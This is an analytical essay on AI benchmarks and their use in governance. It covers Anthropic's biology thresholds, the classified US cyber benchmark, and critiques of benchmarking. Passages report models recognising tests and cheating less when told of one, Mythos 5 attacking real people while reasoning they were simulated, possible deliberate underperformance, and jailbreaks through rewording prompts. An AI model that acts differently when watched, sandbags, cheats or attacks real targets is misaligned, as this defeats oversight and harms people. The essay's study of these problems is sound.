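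In 2025 Anthropic tried to draw out its models' full ability by testing versions without safety training, giving them tools, and sending its decision-makers the best score from any version. Outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably had not reached CB-2, but they questioned one automated biology task. They estimated that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, and they wanted to see whether its score rose with a larger budget. They also noted that the conclusion relied on a small number of experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of its chemical and biological assessment.

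How cautious a company should be also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Unnecessary safeguards hinder legitimate research. To reduce false alarms, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards in August 2026 so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous users are rare. Suppose ten of a million people who ask about biology intend harm. A filter that stops nine of them but blocks 1% of everyone else will block about 10,000 innocent people.

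Too little protection could contribute to a catastrophe, and the risk is not purely theoretical. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. This is Anthropic's own account, and "could have supported" covers a wide range of conduct. Still, the laboratory trial found a small effect on novices, and this case involved scientists, so the trial offers little reassurance here.

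An epidemic could kill a great many people, so it is reasonable to accept many false alarms to prevent one, especially if researchers can apply for an exemption. It also matters whether a company can correct a mistake. Anthropic can tighten or loosen the filters on a model it runs itself, but a developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back. So the same test score could justify releasing a model through a company's own service but withholding its parameters.

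### Models that recognise a test

People taking an IQ test know they are being tested and usually try to do well, which helps the examiner find out what they can do. AI evaluators also want to know how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

The UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In 96% of runs of one alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

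This figure does not show that the model changed its behaviour, or even that it can tell tests from real work. To judge whether it can tell them apart, we would need to know how often the same suspicion appears in ordinary use. If it also appears in 90% of real tasks, it is nearly useless for distinguishing the two, but if it appears in only 5%, it is a very good guide. The finding also comes from a single evaluation, and another might give a quite different rate.

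The model suspected a test in 96% of runs, which makes the results harder to interpret. Researchers could compare those runs with the others, but there would be only about four of these in 100 runs, and they might be unusual in other ways.

Anthropic used a stricter measure in its own audit, counting transcripts with internal signs that the model treated a situation as a test and let this influence an important choice. These made up 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that the company gave little or no estimate of how treating situations as tests changed the model's behaviour. A model will look safer than it is if it becomes more careful when it suspects a test, and more dangerous if it becomes more reckless because it thinks nothing is real.

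A small experiment points to the first possibility. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one task. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of AI behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial task, and being told about a test differs from suspecting one. Unlike the 96% figure, though, it measured a change in behaviour.

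Bad behaviour in a test remains important evidence. During one of the UK institute's cyber evaluations in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend taking such behaviour seriously even when the model says it believes nothing is real, because a model that wrongly decides that a test is simulated could make the same mistake about the real world.

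The main danger for the biology thresholds is that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a January summary by the law firm CMS, reports that the UK institute had found models could do this when instructed to, but had no evidence that they did it spontaneously. Those findings predate the strongest current models. Deliberate failure would matter little for CB-1, since Anthropic already applies the safeguards for it, but much more for CB-2, where weak test results are the main reason Anthropic gives for not treating its models as able to replace weapons experts.

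## The classified US benchmark for cyber capabilities

Anthropic sets its own biology thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, but the US government has begun to make that kind of judgment about hacking. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs officials to create a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities and to use the results to decide which models the government should see before release.

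Officials chose the decision first and then built the classified benchmark to inform it. GPQA, by contrast, began as a research tool that people later suggested using in regulation. Building the test for the decision removes one source of error, because nobody has to treat a chemistry exam as a measure of danger. But the government still needs evidence that acting on the score does some good, which Binet and Simon never had for placing children in special classes.

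### From a score to early access

The order gave the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) and the Secretary of Homeland Security 60 days to build the process. The Secretary of War acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). All three must consult several White House advisers and NIST, CAISI's parent body.

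These officials must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no number or further definition. It leaves "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording could mean that the director only chooses the threshold, or also decides which models are above it. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, pointed out that the final decision therefore belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

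A developer that takes part asks the government whether a model under development is covered. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". It also helps the government choose those partners, who might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The partners can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers get a similar tool.

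The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on the time between partner access and public release. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without congressional authority, which the order does not invoke.

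This matters for where the threshold should be. Let *p* be the chance that a model with a given score is dangerous, *M* the harm that officials prevent by acting on a dangerous model, and *F* the cost of acting on a harmless one. Acting is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

Suppose that *M* is 20 times the cost of an unnecessary 30-day examination. Officials should then examine any model with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being dangerous, or about 5%. Suppose also that blocking a release prevents the same harm but costs ten times as much as an examination when the model is harmless. Officials should then block only models with more than a 10 in 30 chance of being dangerous, or about 33%, so a cut score suited to examinations would block far too many models.

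### What the public has learned

The officials met their 1 August deadline, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also declined to publish the unclassified framework for working with developers, or to say when companies would start using it. Three AI companies had reviewed a draft.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others attended a White House meeting on 4 August, and Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to the arrangement. The public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to another Fortune article.

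Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA had a key role in the testing, but that its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. If "all" in the headline means every model before its release, the agency wants more than the order provides for, since developers need only offer access to covered models.

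Cloud Watch, a Japanese trade publication, reported that open-weight models fall outside the review. The order does not exempt them, so the exclusion must come from the framework or from how officials apply it. If the report is right, the gap is large, because no one can recall an open-weight model after its release. Chinese developers would probably not give the NSA a model a month early under any rules, but American companies publish open-weight models too.

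Several groups tried to get the framework released. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on 3 September that federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, and described criticism from the nonprofit Protect Democracy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups had also called for its publication. Stan added that open-source developers had mostly been left out when the administration previewed the framework to companies.

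The lawsuit relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Classification could justify withholding the test tasks and the threshold, but it is a poor reason to withhold a framework that is not classified.

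The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks, among other things, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK AI Security Institute has since published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so any such restriction has not stopped all sharing.

### Is the process really voluntary?

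The strongest evidence that companies need the government's approval comes from the weeks before the framework was finished. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, ten days after the order, and the public lost access to them. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5.

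On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad release.

For GPT-5.6, the process worked as an approval. The company wanted to release the model, the government asked it to wait, and it waited until the government agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. The paper's author had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would lead to involuntary licensing. The foundation is on the right and the Center for American Progress is on the left, so party loyalty can't easily explain their agreement. But they rely on the same two cases, which makes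 their agreement weaker evidence.

The Center for American Progress also argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, since Altman's message shows that the company would have preferred not to wait. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, including its contract to provide AI for classified defence systems.

These cases show that the government can pressure a company without a licensing law, because the Commerce Department already controls exports. Axios called the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The cases do not show that a benchmark score decided anything. Officials had until August to finish the benchmark, so its threshold probably played no part in June.

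It is much less clear how the process has worked since August. Developers have released several major models, but they may have waited for permission. To tell whether companies need approval, we would need to know what officials asked for after testing a particular model, or what happened to a company that released one against their wishes. If companies do need approval, officials must justify their threshold as a reason to delay or block a model, which requires stronger evidence than justifying an early look.

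### What secrecy protects

Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, as with any held-out benchmark. But unlike in a published ranking, a developer that wants to avoid government attention would want a low score. Training on leaked tasks would raise the score and make the model look more dangerous than it is, so the more serious concern is that a developer would train its model to fail the tasks.

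Secrecy makes it harder for developers to lower a model's score artificially. If they knew the tasks, they could make the model fail those and leave its other hacking skills alone. Otherwise, they have to weaken its hacking ability in general, and then the low score is correct. This benefit is small while the process is voluntary, because a developer can avoid the test by not submitting its model, but it grows if companies cannot safely refuse. Even then, secrecy would not stop a model from recognising a test and deliberately doing badly.

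The tasks may also be dangerous in themselves, which is a good reason to classify them. A realistic task might contain a working attack or reveal a flaw that the NSA has found in software people still use.

The reason for keeping the tasks secret is a weaker reason to hide everything else about the test. CAISI keeps the tasks in PortBench private but publishes models' scores and an account of its methods. The NSA could similarly disclose how many tasks it uses, what kinds of attack they cover, how hard its testers try to draw out a model's ability, and how often repeating the test leads to the same decision. Outsiders could then judge, without seeing the tasks, whether the test deserves some trust.

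The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody outside the process knows who the evaluators are or whether their assumptions are sound. It added that secrecy leaves room for suspicion of favouritism when a company gets approval, and raises similar questions when the government stops a release. The suspicion may be unfounded, but officials who can change a secret threshold cannot easily prove that they didn't change it for a particular company.

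Honest mistakes would also be harder to find. The data behind the combined score proposed for the European Commission are public, so anyone can see that DeepSeek-R1 came near the bottom because it ran out of tokens. People without access to a classified test might not notice a similar fault in it.

The cut score is the hardest part to publish. It might reveal to a hostile government how strong an attack American officials expect to withstand, and a developer could aim to finish just below it. One compromise would be to name some models already on the market that score above it and some that score below. Researchers could compare this list with results from public cyber tests such as ExploitBench. If a model that did badly on every public test was above the cut score and a much stronger one was below it, the NSA would need to explain the discrepancy.

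Tech Policy Press suggests another compromise, in which developers could use a public screen based on computing power or capability to find out whether they face review, while the detailed tests stay classified. This would particularly help small companies that did not see the framework. Under the order they can ask the government whether a model is covered, but they can't plan a release around a threshold they don't know. A public screen would probably send some harmless models for testing, which is acceptable if the next step is only a short examination.

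A columnist at the news site Semafor was less concerned. He accepted that secret tests for medicines or cars would not inspire confidence, but suspected that the government did not yet have much to hide, because the field is as immature as aviation was in the 1920s. He may be right, since estimates of how far Chinese models lag in cyber capabilities depend heavily on the choice of test, but immature tests need more outside criticism than established ones.

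### Who checks the NSA?

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) takes the order to mean that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu objects that experts outside the process cannot catch errors.

AI companies have the same arrangement, and they also have a commercial interest in the result. But Anthropic publishes many of its scores, so outsiders such as Mowshowitz can criticise its reasoning. Outsiders have much less information when the NSA makes the decision.

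The NSA is well qualified in one respect, since it probably knows more than almost anyone about how real attacks work. It also has an interest in designating models, because part of its job is to get into foreign computer systems and each designation gives the government early access to a model that is good at this. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, but the agency could still be tempted to set the threshold low.

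Liu's main remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are run by universities or nonprofit organisations. She names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order does not explain what qualifies a company for early access.

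The proposal would add some time and expense, but the centres' existing contracts should keep both manageable. It would probably catch technical mistakes, such as a broken task or a badly configured model, but would be less effective if the threshold was wrong. The centres are independent of AI companies, but they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and may be reluctant to tell an important client that it chose the wrong threshold. The proposal would be stronger if the centres had to publish an unclassified summary of their findings, including any disagreement with the director.

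### The December deadline for auditors

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. The commitment is separate from Executive Order 14409. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

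The September agreement set no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

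Auditors could find weaknesses that a benchmark misses, such as a company ignoring its own test results. They would not fill the gap Liu identified, because they check the companies and not the NSA's test. The companies also choose and presumably pay them, which is the dependence Liu wanted to avoid.

### State laws and bills in Congress

States have relied more on public disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes a similar approach.

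| Route | What brings a model or company in | Who tests or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A secret cyber threshold, if the developer takes part | Federal agencies, led by the NSA |
| September commitment | The company's signature | The company and an auditor it hires |
| California and New York | Training compute, with most duties depending on revenue | The developer, with outside evaluators optional |

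A company can tell from its own records whether the state laws apply, but training compute is a poor guide to hacking ability. DeepSeek-V3 used roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold, and a small model trained specially for cyberattacks could also fall below it. The federal test targets the danger much more directly. The federal government also does its own testing, but it publishes nothing, whereas the states let the public read a developer's account of its own tests.

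One proposal in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, considers whether private assessors or the government should do the testing. Government testers can use classified knowledge of real attacks and don't depend on developers for business. Private assessors may find it easier to publish criticism of officials, but only if the developer can't replace them over an unwelcome result.

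The Center for American Progress calls the Frontier Act, another recent bill, an early attempt to address some of these problems. The group accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, but it wants Congress to allow this only temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

The government would be much more likely to have to validate the test if developers had a right to challenge it in court. In *Larry P.*, Black pupils could make California defend its IQ tests because federal rules required schools to use validated ones. Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model would have to sue under some other law, and might have to argue its case without seeing the test.

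## Arguments for and against deciding by benchmark

If a developer went to court over the NSA's test, the dispute would be about one benchmark. Researchers and government bodies also disagree about how much officials should rely on any benchmark, and some critics draw on the history of intelligence testing.

### The comparison with IQ tests

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, compared IQ tests with AI benchmarks step by step. They left aside whether machines think like people. Their subject was the tests, which in both fields set standard tasks, score the results and sometimes weight them to produce an overall ranking. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

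1. "Intelligent" is a word of praise as well as a description. Philosophers call such ideas thick concepts, and "healthy" and "open-minded" are other examples.
2. No test can include every task, so its makers choose the tasks they think matter.
3. To show that the test works, they have to choose which outcomes it should predict, and they choose outcomes that people value.
4. People act on the scores, and their actions can make the test look more accurate than it was.
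5. Ethical values therefore enter into both kinds of test, and the makers should state them openly.

One of Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's examples is SuperGLUE, a language benchmark that averages eight tasks into one score. Its makers presented the score as a measure of progress towards general-purpose language understanding, although other people might have chosen eight different tasks. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li preferred HELM, a later set of tests that includes detecting toxic language. HELM's makers said openly that they had chosen tasks for their social importance and that the list was incomplete.

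For the fourth step, they point to schools that give low scorers fewer resources, which can hold those students back and make the test seem right. Judge Peckham warned of this in California's special classes. Something similar may happen to AI methods. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve matching sequences of text, which may have favoured transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Success on the benchmark attracted money and researchers, which improved transformers further.

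The second and third steps are sound, and CAISI's choice of domains is an example. But a value-laden choice of tasks doesn't make the results inaccurate. Values may influence the decision to test whether a model can attack a browser, but they don't affect whether the attack succeeds. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li largely agree, holding that once researchers have made the background choices, only considerations of truth should settle the findings.

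The first step matters less when a benchmark has a modest name, because a label like "can fix reported bugs in software" is mostly a description rather than high praise like "intelligent". The problem returns when someone calls the same bug-fixing result "reasoning".

The fourth step is weaker for AI than for schools. Neural networks have since succeeded outside benchmarks, for example by proving famous open conjectures, so their dominance is not just a product of the tests. Nobody knows whether another method would have done as well with the same investment. But even if one would have, neglecting it did not do harm comparable to depriving a child of an education.

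### Where the comparison fails

AI models, unlike people, have no ancestry or civil rights. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li mention in a footnote that research on human intelligence, unlike work on benchmarks, looks for hereditary and environmental causes of differences. Mistaken beliefs about those causes led to much of the harm in the American cases. Terman and Brigham treated low scores as signs of an inborn deficiency, and so as a reason to segregate people or keep them out of the country. A developer can retrain a model that scores badly, and a hospital that rejects the model has not wronged it.

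However, the people affected by a model do have civil rights. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, says it examined several language models that recommended houses to buyers. It was looking for racial bias and steering, which means directing buyers to different neighbourhoods according to race. A benchmark that wrongly clears such a model harms home buyers.

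Evaluators can also test a model thousands of times, whereas Brigham could not have tested any immigrant twice. People tend to do better the second time, as Binet's nine-year-olds did, but a fresh copy of a model retains nothing from the last attempt. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) collected 35,200 answers from 11 models for one short paper, *Beyond Benchmarks*.

Repetition removes only some errors. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a benchmark score as

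s = q + ξ + ε / B,

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic error, such as the effect of contamination, and ε is random error. B is larger when more of the questions still separate the leading models. Averaging many runs reduces the random error but leaves the systematic error as it was. A Russian farm worker who had never heard of Philadelphia would have failed Goddard's sentence task however often he tried it.

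Nobody can learn the average ability of a people, such as the Chinese, from a ranking of AI models. Brigham drew the wrong conclusions from his scores, but he had at least tested human beings, while CAISI tests products. DeepSeek V4's lag behind the American frontier reflects one company's chips, data, staff and methods.

Benchmarks are weaker evidence than intelligence tests in some respects. Few benchmarks are backed by research comparable to that linking cognitive test scores to job performance, and an exam mark is a poorer guide to a model's practical skills than to a person's. Developers can also replace a model within months, so a careful study of it may soon be out of date.

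The sound parts of the argument are about how people use scores. The choice of tasks reflects someone's priorities, a test's label can imply more than its tasks measure, and a decision that could do great harm needs better evidence. These points apply whether people or models take the test. The comparison does not support the idea that ranking models is itself wrong in the way that ranking races is.

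### The case against

Stanovsky and colleagues object to treating a safety benchmark like a crash test. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at a lower speed, because engineers know which physical factors matter. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may comply when someone changes a detail that should not matter. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that passing the benchmark guarantees nothing about how a model will behave after release.

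To demonstrate this, they put 160 harmful requests from a benchmark called AIR-Bench to each of the 11 models in 20 wordings. The changes were small, such as capital letters or different punctuation. One model refused to explain how to smuggle cocaine in one wording and gave advice in another. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between the best and worst wordings, and for one by as much as 20.

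The effect is real but moderate. For the typical model, about a quarter of the pairs of wordings gave significantly different results, while chance alone would produce about one in 20. The models were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, and another AI model graded their answers. Larger models with separate safety filters might do better or worse.

Requiring a causal theory also seems too strict. Regulators approve medicines that nobody fully understands, because trials show what happens to patients like those who will take them. Evaluators could similarly test models with wordings that ordinary users choose, and estimate from the results how often those users get harmful answers.

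This reply doesn't work for people who want the harmful answer, because they can keep trying. Suppose that a model refuses a request in 95% of wordings. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 wordings will get an answer at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

A regulator worried about misuse needs to know how a model responds to a determined attacker, which an average refusal rate doesn't measure. This objection applies less to tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model that breaks into a browser during a test has shown that it can. A model that fails may still succeed with a better prompt.

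Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, writing in their own name, make a broader case. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and groups the criticisms under nine headings, from poor documentation to dangers that nobody has thought to test for. In one example, a model seemed to be good at recognising collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images that showed drains.

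Another study in the review found that many popular safety benchmarks closely track general capability. A developer could then present a more capable model as safer even if its safety had not improved.

The review by Eriksson and colleagues is a good guide to what can go wrong with benchmarks, but it can't show how often, because they started from one well-known critical paper, followed its references and citations, and kept publications that were mainly about problems with benchmarks. They conclude that benchmarks cannot be the only or the main source of the assurance policymakers want, which leaves room for benchmarks as one source among several.

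In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) are more concerned with who controls the tests. A few wealthy institutions make most of the popular benchmarks. Success on them brings prestige and investment, which help produce still better results, while researchers who work on neglected languages or local harms get little recognition. Branford and Kraft describe this as exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism, terms taken from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. They think most researchers mean well, but they consider the injustice avoidable because the large companies could change the system and do not.

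Opponents of deciding by benchmark find their best evidence in conflicts of interest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, kept the arrangement secret until o3 was announced, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the company's team had used different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks to get better results.

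The FrontierMath arrangement gave outsiders good reason to doubt OpenAI's score, though it does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems. A regulator should not accept results produced under such an arrangement. The wider claim of oppression is harder to accept, because public benchmarks can also help outsiders. Anyone could see from the scores that DeepSeek-V3 had beaten a Meta model trained with far more compute. Without public tests, a lesser-known developer would find it harder to show that its model was better. Branford and Kraft also go too far when they treat reports of near-human reasoning with general suspicion, since experts have now checked AI proofs of important theorems.

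Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI tests often come before an agreed standard and take its place. A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, which experts and affected groups usually negotiate. In other industries, evaluators then test whether a product meets the standard. Companies that build and sell AI models also design many of the tests, which makes them appear to be experts in child safety, elections and other subjects that the tests mention.

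For example, a company might report that its model scores 90 on a fairness benchmark. The score can look like compliance with a standard even if nobody outside the company has agreed what the model must do to be fair, or that 90 is enough. Abdu and Jacobs would keep such tests, writing that "governance by evaluation is not the problem", but they want someone other than the seller to settle the goal first.

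That argument is strong when people disagree about the goal, as they do about fairness. It matters less when almost everyone agrees on the goal, such as keeping a model from helping to attack a hospital's computers. Standards bodies don't guarantee independence either, because powerful companies have often dominated them, as Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge.

### The case for

The argument for using benchmarks is that people will make these decisions anyway and need something to base them on. A hospital has to choose a model or do without one, and a regulator has to decide which developers to examine. Without benchmarks, they would most likely rely on company assurances, compute counts or expert opinion. Benchmarks are worth using if they improve on these, and a benchmark's faults are easier to find and correct when its methods are public.

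Company assurances are the weakest alternative to benchmarks. Companies can influence even a numerical score, as the FrontierMath and Llama 4 cases show, and outsiders would have less to check without a common test.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends compute counts as a first filter because only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, so the rules burden few people. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute to evaluations as the main trigger, arguing that evaluations miss dangers nobody has foreseen. This is an advantage, but officials can use a compute count only to decide where to look. The same paper would use capability evaluations to adjust the compute threshold over time.

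Compute has measurement problems too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that governments in the EU, the US and the UK rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that compute thresholds ignore what happens after training, so it recommends compute only as a preliminary screen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure, a description that also fits benchmark scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses benchmarks in its own definition of frontier AI, which covers systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests.

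Expert judgment can be better or worse than a test. Binet's scale revealed some mistakes by doctors, and a short test in Florida identified gifted children whom teachers had missed. But at Ellis Island, the government doctors' flexible examinations were probably sounder than Goddard's scale. Having to make a decision is a reason to compare the available methods, and sometimes to postpone the decision, but it doesn't justify using a test that does worse than the judgment it replaces.

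The fullest official defence of deciding by benchmark is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It argues that businesses and governments need outside evaluators to help them decide how to adopt AI, and that automated tests give those evaluators a practical start. The tests can cover many tasks and score every model the same way.

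Its guidance addresses many of the critics' points. Evaluators should state why they are testing and define what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark. They should read some of the questions, check for saturation and contamination, and use sound human results for comparison. If an AI model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of its grades. Every model should be scored the same way, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to measure the most each model can do.

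The network also warns that automation tempts evaluators to measure whatever a machine can grade easily. It recommends automated tests mainly as a complement to other methods, for example as a first screen. Eriksson and colleagues, who argue the other side, reached a similar conclusion.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance in January 2026, partly to inform purchasing decisions. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. These organisations are also the least able to notice an unsuitable benchmark, so they probably need the guidance most.

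NIST has also tried to improve the tests. In NIST's *New Report*, CAISI and another NIST laboratory proposed better statistical models for benchmark results. A score normally measures accuracy on the questions in the test, but a buyer wants to know how accurate a model would be on other, similar questions. NIST tried the method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that it could estimate this wider accuracy, its uncertainty and the difficulty of each question. Defense One (2026) reported that a separate voluntary programme gives developers unseen data and scores all their models in the same way. Its first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

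The draft guidance is a fair example of correction in public. NIST invited comments for 60 days and asked when benchmarks are less useful than other methods. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented findings on the reliability of AI agents. NFHA and 17 other groups strongly supported the effort to make evaluation more consistent, but objected that the draft gave too little guidance on testing for discrimination. In their experience, the most important decisions came at the start, when evaluators chose what to measure. NIST did not plan to publish the comments, so the only public ones are those that commenters released themselves.

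A decision based on a measurement may stand even after the measurement is corrected. Nationality quotas outlasted Brigham's retraction by decades, though the tests had probably not caused them. Even when a decision does depend on a score, someone has to be responsible for reviewing the decision after the score turns out to be wrong.

Public correction also costs money. Esposito and Zhang argue that private companies will invest too little in good benchmarks because most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a new set of difficult questions would cost $2 million to write and be worth a total of $10 million to regulators, buyers and researchers. A company that could recover only a tenth of that value would lose $1 million. The problem gets worse as models improve, because fewer experts can write questions that the best models fail.

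### What each side would require

| Source | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Stanovsky and colleagues | Human oversight of high-risk uses, with audits of real results; warnings for users in low-risk ones |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Clear documentation, realistic tasks, checks for gaming, regular updates, and attention to errors as well as successes |
| Branford and Kraft | Repeated tests of each particular use, which affected people can debate and contest |
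| Abdu and Jacobs | Agreement on standards before testing, with a voice for the public and for experts in the harm concerned |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | A stated purpose, a defined construct, suitable difficulty, and human checks of automated grading |
| NFHA | Tests for discrimination, human review, monitoring after deployment, and advice on what to do if a test finds harm |
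| Esposito and Zhang | Secret questions, public procedures, independent control and public funding |

Most critics and defenders want evaluators to define what they are measuring, make the test resemble the real use and combine it with other evidence. That is more agreement than the titles of their papers suggest. The two sides disagree more about who should decide and how much to publish.

Eriksson and colleagues want transparent benchmarks, but publishing the questions risks contamination, and the network suggests keeping them private. Esposito and Zhang offer a reasonable compromise, in which evaluators would keep current questions secret but publish how they choose, grade and replace them. Benchmark makers could also release retired questions so that outsiders could look for mistakes.

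Public debate is most useful for deciding what a model ought to do. Home buyers and civil rights lawyers can help decide what counts as steering, but a vote would not help establish whether an attack on a browser works. Debate also takes time, and if a body deliberates for two years over each test, few people will still be using the models it judges.

Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate applications and avoid benchmarks altogether. Their approach suits a hospital, where a doctor can review each diagnosis, though they recognise that a reviewer may start approving everything. The hospital could check for this by occasionally inserting a known mistake. But the approach does little about misuse. A criminal who downloads a model to attack a bank won't register the use as high-risk or have anyone supervise it, so governments still need to know what the model can do.

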